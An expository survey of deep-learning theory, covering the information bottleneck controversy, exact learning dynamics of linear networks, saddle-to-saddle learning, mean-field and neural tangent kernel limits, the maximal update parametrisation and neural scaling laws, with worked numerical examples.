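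Part of the original intuition survives, because a network that generalises has to ignore any part of the input that is pure noise. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. Its information about the useless inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the input as a whole did not fall. The network discarded information about the useless inputs while it was still learning from the useful ones, so there was no separate compression phase that could be detected by measuring total information.

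### Infinite or constant

Bins were necessary because the true mutual information is infinite both before and after training, so it can't show what training changes. If the input is continuous, so is the activation of a tanh neuron. Each further decimal place of the activation gives about 3.3 more bits of information about the input, and the number of decimal places is unlimited.

With a finite list of inputs, such as the 4,096 patterns, the mutual information is finite but doesn't change. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for functions like tanh, nearly every choice of weights gives each pattern its own activation vector, so the layer always carries the full 12 bits. They conclude that the rises and falls in the earlier plots must be estimation errors.

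Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen part of this problem. In a section on the crucial role of noise, they say that mutual information can't distinguish simple rules from complicated ones when functions are deterministic, and they recommend treating the outputs as probabilities. This is a reasonable way to define a finite quantity, but the networks they trained had no noise in their hidden layers. It therefore remains unclear why the amount of information that would survive added noise should affect how well those networks generalise.

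### What the bins were tracking

A wrong estimate of mutual information can still track a real property of the network. To look for one, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. This noise makes the mutual information finite and meaningful for the network itself. A little noise did not hurt accuracy on handwritten digits, where networks with and without it made about 50 errors on the validation images.

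In a noisy version of the original tanh network, the information in the fifth layer rose until about the 28th pass as the activation vectors spread out. It began to fall around the 80th, as vectors of the same class drew together. Once two vectors are closer than the noise, the next layer can't reliably tell them apart. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned figure for the same network tracked this clustering, because clustered vectors occupy fewer bins. On their reading, the change observed in the 2017 experiments was real but had been misnamed.

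Goldfeld and colleagues also saw compression in a noisy linear network, whose units cannot saturate. This corrects Saxe and colleagues on one point, because it shows that saturation is only one way for representations to cluster.

Clustering didn't explain generalisation either. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the noisy tanh network with a constraint on its weights that kept most neurons out of the flat parts of tanh. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, test loss started to rise after about 3,200 passes, while two of the layers were compressing. These results come from one small task, and Goldfeld and colleagues say only that compression and generalisation "may not be causally related".

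The binned figure doesn't reliably measure clustering in larger networks. In a convolutional network that classifies digits, it stayed close to its maximum throughout training, even with just two bins per neuron, even though distances between activation vectors showed the classes separating in the later layers. Measuring the geometry directly, as manifold capacity does, is better for such a network.

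### The reply, and a split literature

Tishby's side answered on the public review site while the 2018 paper was still under review for the ICLR conference. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", Tishby's side accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with the two additional estimators and still found no compression. Another group then tested the ReLU example with its own estimator and saw both phases.

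More experiments didn't settle the dispute. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, let the bins adjust to the activations. ReLU networks then compressed in some runs and not in others, and the average over 50 runs had no distinct phases. Networks with several other activation functions that don't saturate at both ends did compress, though less than tanh networks. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in convolutional networks, even with tanh. Following a 2020 review, Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed compression, six that didn't, and nine with mixed results.

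Tishby's student Shwartz-Ziv continued to support the theory in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which again describes a fast phase of fitting followed by a slow phase of compression. One of the papers in the thesis studies infinitely wide networks, for which one can calculate information quantities without binning. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, no compression phase was observed in that paper.

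### Networks that really round their numbers

Lorenzen and colleagues wanted to remove the estimator as a source of disagreement. They trained networks whose activations have a precision of 8 bits, so a neuron can output at most 256 different values in any one pass through the data. The network rounds the activations as it runs, so each layer receives only the rounded values from the layer before. One can then compute the mutual information exactly by counting states.

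On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed in every case. The last hidden layer compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the first results were not artefacts of binning, but that the critics were right that compression is not general.

Both conclusions hold, but the first applies more narrowly than it may seem to. The exact measurement shows that a tanh network can lose information if it computes at low precision, but the 2017 networks computed at high precision. Thirty bins correspond to a precision of about 5 bits, and when Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks at 4 bits, the networks fitted the data worse. A network can therefore use the digits that binning discards. For a ReLU network, their calculation with 30 bins even suggested that some later layers contained more information about the label than earlier ones, which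 is impossible in the network itself.

The counting network shows how much binning can distort a measurement of information. With bins of width 1, starting at zero, its hidden layer carries 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the answer, as before. Halving every weight and bias that feeds the hidden neurons, and doubling the two output weights, leaves the output the same for every possible input. The hidden activations become (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the first three fall in the same bins. The measured information drops to 0.81 bits about the input and 0.31 bits about the answer, even though the network still computes the answer perfectly from that layer. The drop comes entirely from the size of the bins relative to the activations. Saxe and colleagues make the same point with a linear network and added noise.

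A summary statistic of this kind can therefore reflect the method of measurement instead of the network. Two easy tests for this are rescaling the weights in a way that leaves the output unchanged and moving the bin edges. If either changes the statistic, a change in its value during training doesn't by itself show anything about learning.

### What is left of the theory

Exact measurement helps little with larger networks. Lorenzen and colleagues saw compression on handwritten digits when the network included a layer of only two neurons, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Networks without that layer exceeded 95%, but the information stayed at its maximum in nearly every layer, even at 8 bits per neuron, so the researchers call the exact analysis a limited tool. It is even less promising for a language model, which has thousands of neurons in a layer. At just one bit per neuron, such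 a layer has far more possible states than anyone has texts to feed it, so almost every text would get its own state. Reporting compression in a language model therefore requires some noise, grouping or approximation, and the result will depend partly on that choice.

The information bottleneck is more promising as a training goal than as a description of ordinary networks. Saxe and colleagues leave this possibility open. In a network with built-in noise or rounding, the information is finite and is a property of the network, so a developer can add a loss term that rewards compression and test whether it helps.

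Simon and colleagues, in their 2026 case for a physics-like theory of training, treat the information-theoretic perspective as a separate approach from their own. They accept coarse summaries, which would make up most of their theory, but they want predictions that can be checked with simple, repeatable measurements. The bottleneck theory made a bold prediction, that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent first fit and then compress. Its measurements were simple, but the results changed when another group used different bins.

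## Describing how a network learns: the solvable case of linear networks

The bottleneck theory tracked training with a quantity that proved very hard to measure. Researchers can instead start from the training procedure, which they know exactly because they wrote it.

### The case for explaining training

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that it is better to look for understanding in how a network learns than in its trained weights. A programmer can define an image network and its training in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can read and understand. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody can explain how these distinguish a cat from a dog, except by describing the arithmetic.

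The argument depends on whether a skill has a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go seems to have no such short list of rules. People have long tried to distil the game into books, but any short list omits rules that would improve play a good deal. Recognising everyday objects is probably more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. In 2019, engineers could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

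The architecture, the loss and the learning rule fit on a few pages, and they are more useful than a set of finished weights for building something new. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that anyone will find a summary like the temperature of a gas. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

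An engineer can't tell from the recipe alone whether training produced the counting network or the difference network, which need different repairs. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses artificial networks for which researchers know the wiring, the learning rule and the entire training history, and it treats what it would mean to understand them as an open question.

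Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day find a compact language for trained networks. They would consider it useful if programmers could write a powerful network in it directly, without training. A list of the 200 or so neurons that control a language model's choice between "is" and "are" falls far short of that standard, but it is still a fairly short description of one behaviour. Their argument is strong against a short description of everything a network does, but much weaker against short descriptions of particular behaviours.

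The recipe also doesn't show what a network will learn first or how long that will take. To find out, readers have to solve the equations that the code implements, which is possible for linear networks.

### Linear maps, nonlinear learning

Without nonlinear functions, a network with one hidden layer just multiplies the input by one matrix of weights and then by another:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

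The product $W_2 W_1$ is a single matrix, so the hidden layer doesn't extend what the network can represent. A linear network can't do the counting network's task, because if the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give 1, then (1, 1) has to give 2.

The hidden layer changes how the network learns because gradient descent adjusts the two matrices separately. In the smallest case, each layer has one neuron, the weights are $a$ and $b$, and the output is $abx$. Changing $a$ affects the output in proportion to $b$, and vice versa. When both weights are close to zero, changing either one alone has almost no effect, so training is very slow even though the error is large. As one weight grows, the other learns faster. The point where both are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

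Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a large linear network can behave like many copies of this small one. They began with the matrix $\Sigma$ of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits it into a sum of patterns:

$$\Sigma = \sum_k s_k \, \mathbf{p}_k \mathbf{q}_k^{T}$$

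Each pattern links one combination of inputs, $\mathbf{q}_k$, to one combination of outputs, $\mathbf{p}_k$, and $s_k$ is its strength. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights line up with the patterns. The patterns then don't interfere with each other. Each has its own weight $a$ into the hidden layer and its own weight $b$ out of it, and these follow

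$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab) \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The equations treat training as continuous, which is accurate if the steps are small.

Under these equations $a^2$ and $b^2$ always change at the same rate, so the difference between them is constant. If both weights start small, that difference is tiny, and one can set $a = b$. The strength of the pattern in the network is $u = ab$, and the product rule gives

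$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - ab) = 2u(s - u)$$

Growth is slow at first because $u$ is small, then speeds up, and stops when $u$ reaches $s$. (Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it runs out of room.) Solving it gives the time needed to get from a starting strength $u_0$ to any later strength $u$:

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{u(s - u_0)}{u_0(s - u)}$$

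At half strength, where $u = s/2$, this simplifies to $\frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{s - u_0}{u_0}$. Let $u_0$ be 0.01. A pattern with $s = 4$ reaches half strength after $\frac{1}{8} \ln 399$, or about 0.75 $\tau$. A pattern with $s = 1$ takes $\frac{1}{2} \ln 99$, or about 2.3 $\tau$. A linear network without a hidden layer follows the simpler law $\tau \, du/dt = s - u$, and its times hardly depend on the strength:

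| Strength $s$ | Half strength, with a hidden layer | Half strength, without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 $\tau$ | 0.69 $\tau$ |
| 1 | 2.3 $\tau$ | 0.68 $\tau$ |
| 0.1 | 11 $\tau$ | 0.59 $\tau$ |

With the hidden layer, the network learns the first two patterns in separate steps. The stronger one is 90% complete after about 1.0 $\tau$, before the weaker one reaches 10% at about 1.2 $\tau$. Smaller starting weights delay each rise without slowing it. If $u_0$ is one millionth, the patterns reach half strength at 1.9 $\tau$ and 6.9 $\tau$, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 0.55 $\tau$ and 2.2 $\tau$. The loss therefore stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply. As *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) explains, the network is close to a saddle point on each plateau. So far, it has learned the strongest patterns and almost nothing of the others.

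### Noise comes last

The weakest patterns in a set of training data are often due to chance in the sample, and a network that learns them is overfitting. Developers commonly guard against this with early stopping, ending training once performance on held-out data stops improving. The law may explain why this can work. If training stops at 5 $\tau$, the pattern of strength 1 is more than 99% complete, but the pattern of strength 0.1 is only 23% complete. Without the hidden layer, both would be about 99% complete by then.

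Simon and colleagues describe the benefit for generalisation as a hypothesis. That caution seems right, because training sorts patterns by strength, and a real pattern can be weaker than an accidental one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, calculated when this happens for a category hidden in random data. Suppose that $K_o$ of $N_o$ items belong to the category and have each of its $K_f$ features with probability $p$. Every other combination of item and feature occurs with probability $q$, and there are $N_f$ features in all. The quantity that matters is

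$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

If $C$ is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category, no matter when training stops. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$. The network can learn a category of 40 items and 40 features, which has a $C$ of 1.26, but not one of 30 items and 30 features, which has a $C$ of 0.71.

### How well nonlinear networks follow the law

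In 2013 Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of a linear network and a network with tanh neurons. They trained both from small random weights that weren't aligned with the patterns, on a task with 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features that followed a branching tree. They call the formula a "reasonable approximation" to both networks and add that the agreement is probably "problem dependent".

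The test was also an easy one. A tanh network with small weights starts out almost linear. The task also didn't require nonlinearity, because the 32 inputs were orthogonal and a linear map can match orthogonal inputs to any outputs. Saxe and colleagues don't expect their solutions to remain accurate once a network leaves its nearly linear range.

The analysis was useful for choosing starting weights because it implied that a very deep linear network can learn almost as fast as a shallow one if every pattern starts with a substantial strength. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of increasing depth, up to 100 layers, on handwritten digits. Learning took longer in deeper networks when they started with the usual random weights, but not when they started with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's claim that understanding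 training helps people build networks, since the result didn't require interpreting a trained network.

### Children's concepts

The 2018 study, published in PNAS in 2019, applied the law to how children learn the properties of things. Children usually distinguish broad categories before narrow ones, and their knowledge can reorganise suddenly after long periods without change. Earlier researchers had reproduced these patterns by simulating nonlinear networks, but could not say exactly which properties of the data or the network caused them.

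Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with a hidden layer to predict the properties of items. When the properties form a hierarchy, the broad distinctions are the strongest patterns in the data, so the network learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally one bird from another. A network without a hidden layer learns all these distinctions at about the same time.

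The law also explains why children sometimes believe things nobody could have taught them, such as that worms have bones. A network might learn about four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flight for the canary. The network first learns the strongest pattern, which treats all four items alike. Its prediction that a salmon can fly is then 0.25, because a quarter of the items fly. The next pattern separates animals from plants and raises the prediction to 0.5, because half of the animals fly. Only the pattern that separates canaries from salmon lowers it to the correct value of 0. The prediction about salmon therefore gets worse for a time while the network improves overall. Saxe and colleagues proved that this never happens in a network without a hidden layer.

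The theory matches children's learning qualitatively, in the order and shape of the changes, but nobody fitted it to the ages at which particular children learned particular things. It can also accommodate more than one order. In naming tasks, people usually do best at a middle level, with "bird" before either "animal" or "robin", whereas data from a simple family tree would favour the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues show that a different arrangement of similarities favours the middle level. To test the theory on this point, someone would first have to measure which arrangement children encounter.

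The solution bears on the choice between describing neurons and describing layers, because it determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. A rotation changes what every neuron responds to but not how similar the layer's responses to any two items are. Two networks that start from different small weights therefore end up with different neurons but nearly identical similarities between items. If the starting weights are large, the similarities differ too.

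### What the linear model leaves out

A linear network can't make its response to one input depend on another, so it can't model anything that depends on context. Saxe and colleagues also list understanding other minds, discovering causes and keeping track of who did what in an event among the abilities their model doesn't capture, and they say it covers very little of how people use concepts. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) points out another gap, which is that the results come from having several layers and don't depend on how a single neuron learns or how many connections it has.

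The explanation is short partly because a linear network trained on squared error uses only the correlations in its data. Learning therefore depends only on a list of patterns and their strengths, however many facts about canaries and balloons the data contain. A nonlinear network can respond to much more than correlations, so Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about summarising the data still apply to it.

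### Steps in nonlinear networks

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of stepwise learning beyond linear networks, to networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first every neuron is dormant, with weights near zero. During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that best matches the network's remaining error, while its weights stay small. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to affect the output, and the loss drops. The active neurons then adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further, and the remaining dormant neurons turn to match the error that is left.

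Kunin and colleagues use this description to predict the order, timing and size of the drops, and their predictions match experiments on several architectures, including networks that learn modular addition. They proved that the description becomes exact as the starting weights shrink, but only for one very simple kind of linear network, and there is still no general proof.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) also covers convolutional and attention-based networks. In its framework, a network moves in steps from solutions that need few hidden neurons, filters or attention heads to solutions that need more. The paper distinguishes steps caused by the data, which produce weight matrices built from a few patterns, from steps caused by the starting weights, which produce matrices with many zeros.

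Deep nonlinear networks are harder to analyze, and most of the results concern the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long this plateau lasts in networks with smooth activation functions. Its length depends on how many layers start with small weights, and much less on the total number of layers. Making those weights ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount of time to the plateau if two layers start small, but makes it about ten times as long if three do and about a hundred times as long if four do.

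Rawal and DeWeese also found a case without separate steps. When a network has a single output, all the components of the task that it starts to learn as it leaves the first plateau grow together, in fixed proportions. A linear network with one output would also learn in one step, because the correlation matrix has only one row and so contains only one pattern.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved that a deep ReLU network's best direction out of the first saddle point is dominated by one pattern in the deeper layers, as in the linear case. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the randomness of ordinary training leaves the steps essentially intact, though it studied only linear networks.

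Researchers have seen stepwise loss curves in larger systems, and Rawal and DeWeese cite examples from residual networks and vision transformers. But according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established theoretically that deeper networks move from saddle point to saddle point throughout training.

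## Describing very wide and very deep networks with the methods of physics

Saxe and colleagues left out the nonlinear functions, which let them solve their networks exactly. Physicists more often keep a system's complications and let one of its sizes grow without bound. Yasaman Bahri described this approach to the Simons Foundation after the DeepMath conference: "Often you start by taking the limits and perturbing from there."

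Averages over a wide layer are steady for the same reason as the pressure of a gas, which averages over so many collisions that it hardly varies from moment to moment. The average of $n$ independent quantities varies by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the random variation in an average over 10,000 neurons is a tenth of that over 100. In the limit of infinite width, the variation disappears, and a few averages obey equations that involve only those averages. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares this limit to networks that have far more weights than they need. The approach is called mean-field theory because it replaces the many separate influences on a neuron with their average effect. "Perturbing" the theory means adding corrections for layers of finite width.

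### How far a signal travels

Take a network before training. Each neuron has $N$ inputs, and its weights are random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Its bias is random too, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The neuron adds up many small random contributions, so when $N$ is large its sum follows a normal distribution. A single number per layer, the variance $q_l$ of these sums, then measures the size of the signal, and it follows a simple rule from one layer to the next:

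$$q_{l+1} = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\sqrt{q_l}\, z)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, $z$ is a standard normal variable and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $z$. With ReLU, half the sums are negative and become zero, so the rule reduces to $q_{l+1} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2} q_l + \sigma_b^2$. If $\sigma_w^2$ is 1.8 and $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.1, a signal that starts at 4 goes to 3.7, then 3.43, and eventually settles at 1.

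A network also has to keep different inputs apart. Let $u$ and $v$ be the sums that the same neuron computes for two inputs, and let $q^{ab}$ be their covariance. It follows a similar rule:

$$q^{ab}_{l+1} = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(u)\phi(v)\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

Once the signal has settled at its final size $q^*$, the ratio $c = q^{ab}/q^*$ measures how similar the two responses are, and it equals 1 if the layer can't tell the inputs apart. For two inputs that are already close, each layer multiplies the remaining difference, $1 - c$, by roughly

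$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\, z)^2\right]$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function. The slope of ReLU is 1 for half of the sums and 0 for the rest, so in the example $\chi$ is 1.8/2 = 0.9. After $l$ layers the difference has shrunk by $\chi^l$, which is the same as $e^{-l/\xi}$ with a depth scale of $\xi = -1/\ln \chi$.

| $\chi$ | Depth scale $\xi$ | Difference left after 100 layers |
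|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 layers | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 layers | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 layers | 90% |

At $\chi = 0.9$, a 100-layer network responds almost identically to every input, which makes it hard to train. In a tanh network, $\chi$ can also exceed 1. Nearly identical inputs then grow further apart with each layer, so a tiny change to a photograph produces an unrelated response. Physicists call this chaos.

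As the error travels back through the network during training, each layer also multiplies the average squared gradient by $\chi$, so gradients vanish when $\chi$ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1. Ben Poole and colleagues (2016) had worked out the recursions in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) tested what these recursions imply for training and found that networks could learn up to a depth of about six depth scales, or about 57 layers at $\chi = 0.9$ and 600 at $\chi = 0.99$.

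### Ten thousand layers

Setting $\chi$ to 1 should therefore allow networks of almost any depth, but $\chi$ is only an average over directions. Suppose a layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by 1.5 in one direction and by 0.5 in another. The average is 1, yet 20 such layers multiply the squared length by about 3,300 in the first direction and by about a millionth in the second.

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Lechao Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) initialized convolutional networks with length-preserving orthogonal weights, as Saxe and colleagues had done for 100-layer linear networks. They put an orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else, so that at the start of training each layer rotates the information at each position without mixing it with information from neighbouring positions.

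With tanh neurons and $\chi$ set close to 1, they trained convolutional networks of 10,000 layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The networks had no shortcut connections and no batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. People had previously used one or the other to train very deep networks.

The Simons Foundation reported that the special architectures turned out to be unnecessary, which is correct for getting the training to work. But accuracy on new images stopped improving after some tens or hundreds of layers, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that shortcut connections and normalisation probably also help to define a good model. Mean-field theory did impressively well at predicting which starting weights would make a 10,000-layer network trainable, but it didn't predict that the extra layers would be of so little use.

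### Very wide networks as kernel methods

The recursions describe a network before training. To follow it during training, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, looked at how a training step on one input affects the output for another. The effect depends on how far the two outputs rely on the same weights:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

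This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. We can check it on the counting network. If we train only its output weights, the gradient for an input is its pair of hidden activations, which is (2, 1) for inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) for inputs (1, 0). The kernel between the two is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 1 on inputs (1, 1) should therefore lower the output for (1, 0) by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. The training step worked out at the beginning did lower it from 1 to 0.8.

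Normally the kernel changes as the weights change. In a very wide network it barely does, and the reason is in how the output adds up. Theorists usually write the output of a network with $n$ hidden neurons as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, h_i(x)$$

where $h_i$ is a neuron's activation and $v_i$ its output weight. To change the output by 1, it is enough for each activation to shift by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the helpful direction, because $n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = 1$. With 10,000 neurons the shift is about 0.01 each. The network learns the task while every neuron goes on responding to nearly the same things as before.

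If the kernel is constant, one can solve the training equations. With half the squared error as the loss and very small steps, the output for any input $x$ at time $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1} \left(I - e^{-\Theta(X,X)\, t}\right)\left(y - f_0(X)\right)$$

where $X$ stands for all the training inputs, $y$ for their correct answers, and $I$ for the identity matrix. For a single training input with $\Theta(X, X) = 2$, the error shrinks as $e^{-2t}$. A new input whose kernel with it is 1 ends up receiving half of the correction. This makes the network a kernel method, an older kind of machine learning that predicts from the similarity between a new case and the training cases, with similarities that someone fixes in advance. Here the architecture and the variance of the starting weights fix them.

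*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared this solution with real training and found close agreement for wide but finite networks. The solution has no plateaus like those of linear networks with small starting weights. In it, the network learns every pattern in the data from the start, each at its own fixed rate.

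### Testing the infinite network on CIFAR-10

The kernel of an infinitely wide network can be stored as a table of numbers, even though the network itself cannot be stored. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute this table exactly for convolutional networks and tested the method on CIFAR-10. Their best kernel, for an 11-layer network, classified 77% of new images correctly, about 10 percentage points better than earlier methods of this kind and about 6 points worse than finite networks of the same design.

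A network with infinitely many weights doesn't memorise the noise in the training images, because the equivalent kernel method favours smooth answers by default. Much of a convolutional network's accuracy therefore seems to come from its architecture rather than the features it learns. But Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had switched off batch normalisation and similar aids in the finite networks, and networks that use them score well above 90%. The 6-point gap is a fair estimate of how far a fixed kernel falls behind a plain network, but it underestimates the gap to a network that uses these aids.

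The kernel loses something because its features don't change, which is the main objection to this theory as an account of deep learning. Training of this kind is the lazy training that Chou and colleagues compared with rich training. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, give a clean example of the cost. They compared a network of 75 hidden neurons, about 11,300 weights in all, with a model that had 33,750 random features and trained only its output weights. Although the random features outnumbered the network's weights three to one, the network made smaller errors once it had enough data. (To reach its best error, they started the network close to the right answer, so this shows what learned features can achieve, and not that ordinary training finds them.)

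### A scaling that keeps features moving

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, point out that rescaling the output of a network of ordinary width can make it lazy. Rescaling can also keep a very wide network from being lazy. If the sum over neurons has $1/n$ in front instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, each activation has to shift by about 1, rather than by a tiny amount, to change the output by 1, however wide the layer is.

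Several groups had studied this scaling for networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended it to networks of any depth. They proved that, for a broad family of scalings, an infinitely wide network either learns features or behaves as a fixed kernel, but never both. One of these scalings, which they named the maximal update parametrisation, lets every layer change as much as it can without the activations growing without bound. They tested its infinite-width limit on learning word meanings from text and on recognising new characters from a few examples, two tasks that depend on learned features. It did better than both the fixed kernel and finite networks, which approached it as they became wider.

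The theory had a practical use almost immediately. Developers tune settings such as the learning rate by trial and error, which is impractical for a very large model, and under the usual scaling the best learning rate changes with width. In a hidden layer where each neuron has $n$ inputs, the popular training method Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. The effects of these movements on the neuron's weighted sum tend to add up, so the sum changes by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. To keep that change constant as the network widens, developers have to divide the learning rate by the same factor that the width is multiplied by, which is 32 when going from 256 neurons to 8,192.

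Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this on language models in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters (weights and biases) and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. They also beat the published results of BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, using settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model. Settings that reduce overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer reliably.

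This is some of the best evidence that a description in terms of width and averages can guide engineering. It only partly answers the objection about frozen features. The equations for the lazy limit have a one-line solution, while those for the feature-learning limit generally have to be solved numerically, which takes a lot of computation for deep networks.

### Scaling laws

Some regularities turned up in experiments before any theory predicted them. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size and of the amount of training text, over a very wide range. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a slightly different law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

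$$L(N, T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants fitted to measurements. Like the gas laws, the formula relates a few large-scale quantities.

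The exponents have large financial consequences because they determine how a developer should divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Halving the part of the loss that depends on size takes 1,024 times as many parameters if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but only about 8 times as many if it is 0.34. Kaplan and colleagues found exponents below 0.1, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Much of that difference may come from the formulas, since Kaplan's has no $E$. But when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted Hoffmann's formula to the same data, they also got a different exponent for data, about 0.37 instead of 0.28. Anyone proposing a theory that predicts the exponents would have to specify which of these measurements it predicts.

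### A regression that obeys scaling laws

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan looked for the simplest system in which scaling laws appear and one can calculate everything. Their study came out in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in 2026. Its basic model is ridge regression, which fits weights $w$ to $P$ examples by minimising

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} (x_\mu \cdot w - y_\mu)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

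The second term, the ridge, penalises large weights to prevent overfitting. A finite sample gives a distorted picture of how the inputs vary, and Atanasov and colleagues show that this distortion has the same average effect as a larger penalty. The regression behaves as if the ridge were not $\lambda$ but $\kappa$, where

$$\lambda = \kappa \left(1 - \frac{D(\kappa)}{P}\right) \qquad D(\kappa) = \sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{\eta_k + \kappa}$$

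Here $\eta_k$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $k$, and $D$ roughly counts the directions whose variance is larger than $\kappa$. (Physicists call such an adjustment of a constant renormalisation.)

Suppose there are 200 directions of variance 1, 100 examples, and no penalty. Then $D$ must equal 100, so $\kappa$ equals 1. The regression has twice as many weights as examples and could fit any noise, but it behaves as though it had a substantial penalty, and on average it recovers half of the true weight in each direction. Cengiz Pehlevan suggested to Europa Press that the same mechanism could explain why very large networks avoid overfitting.

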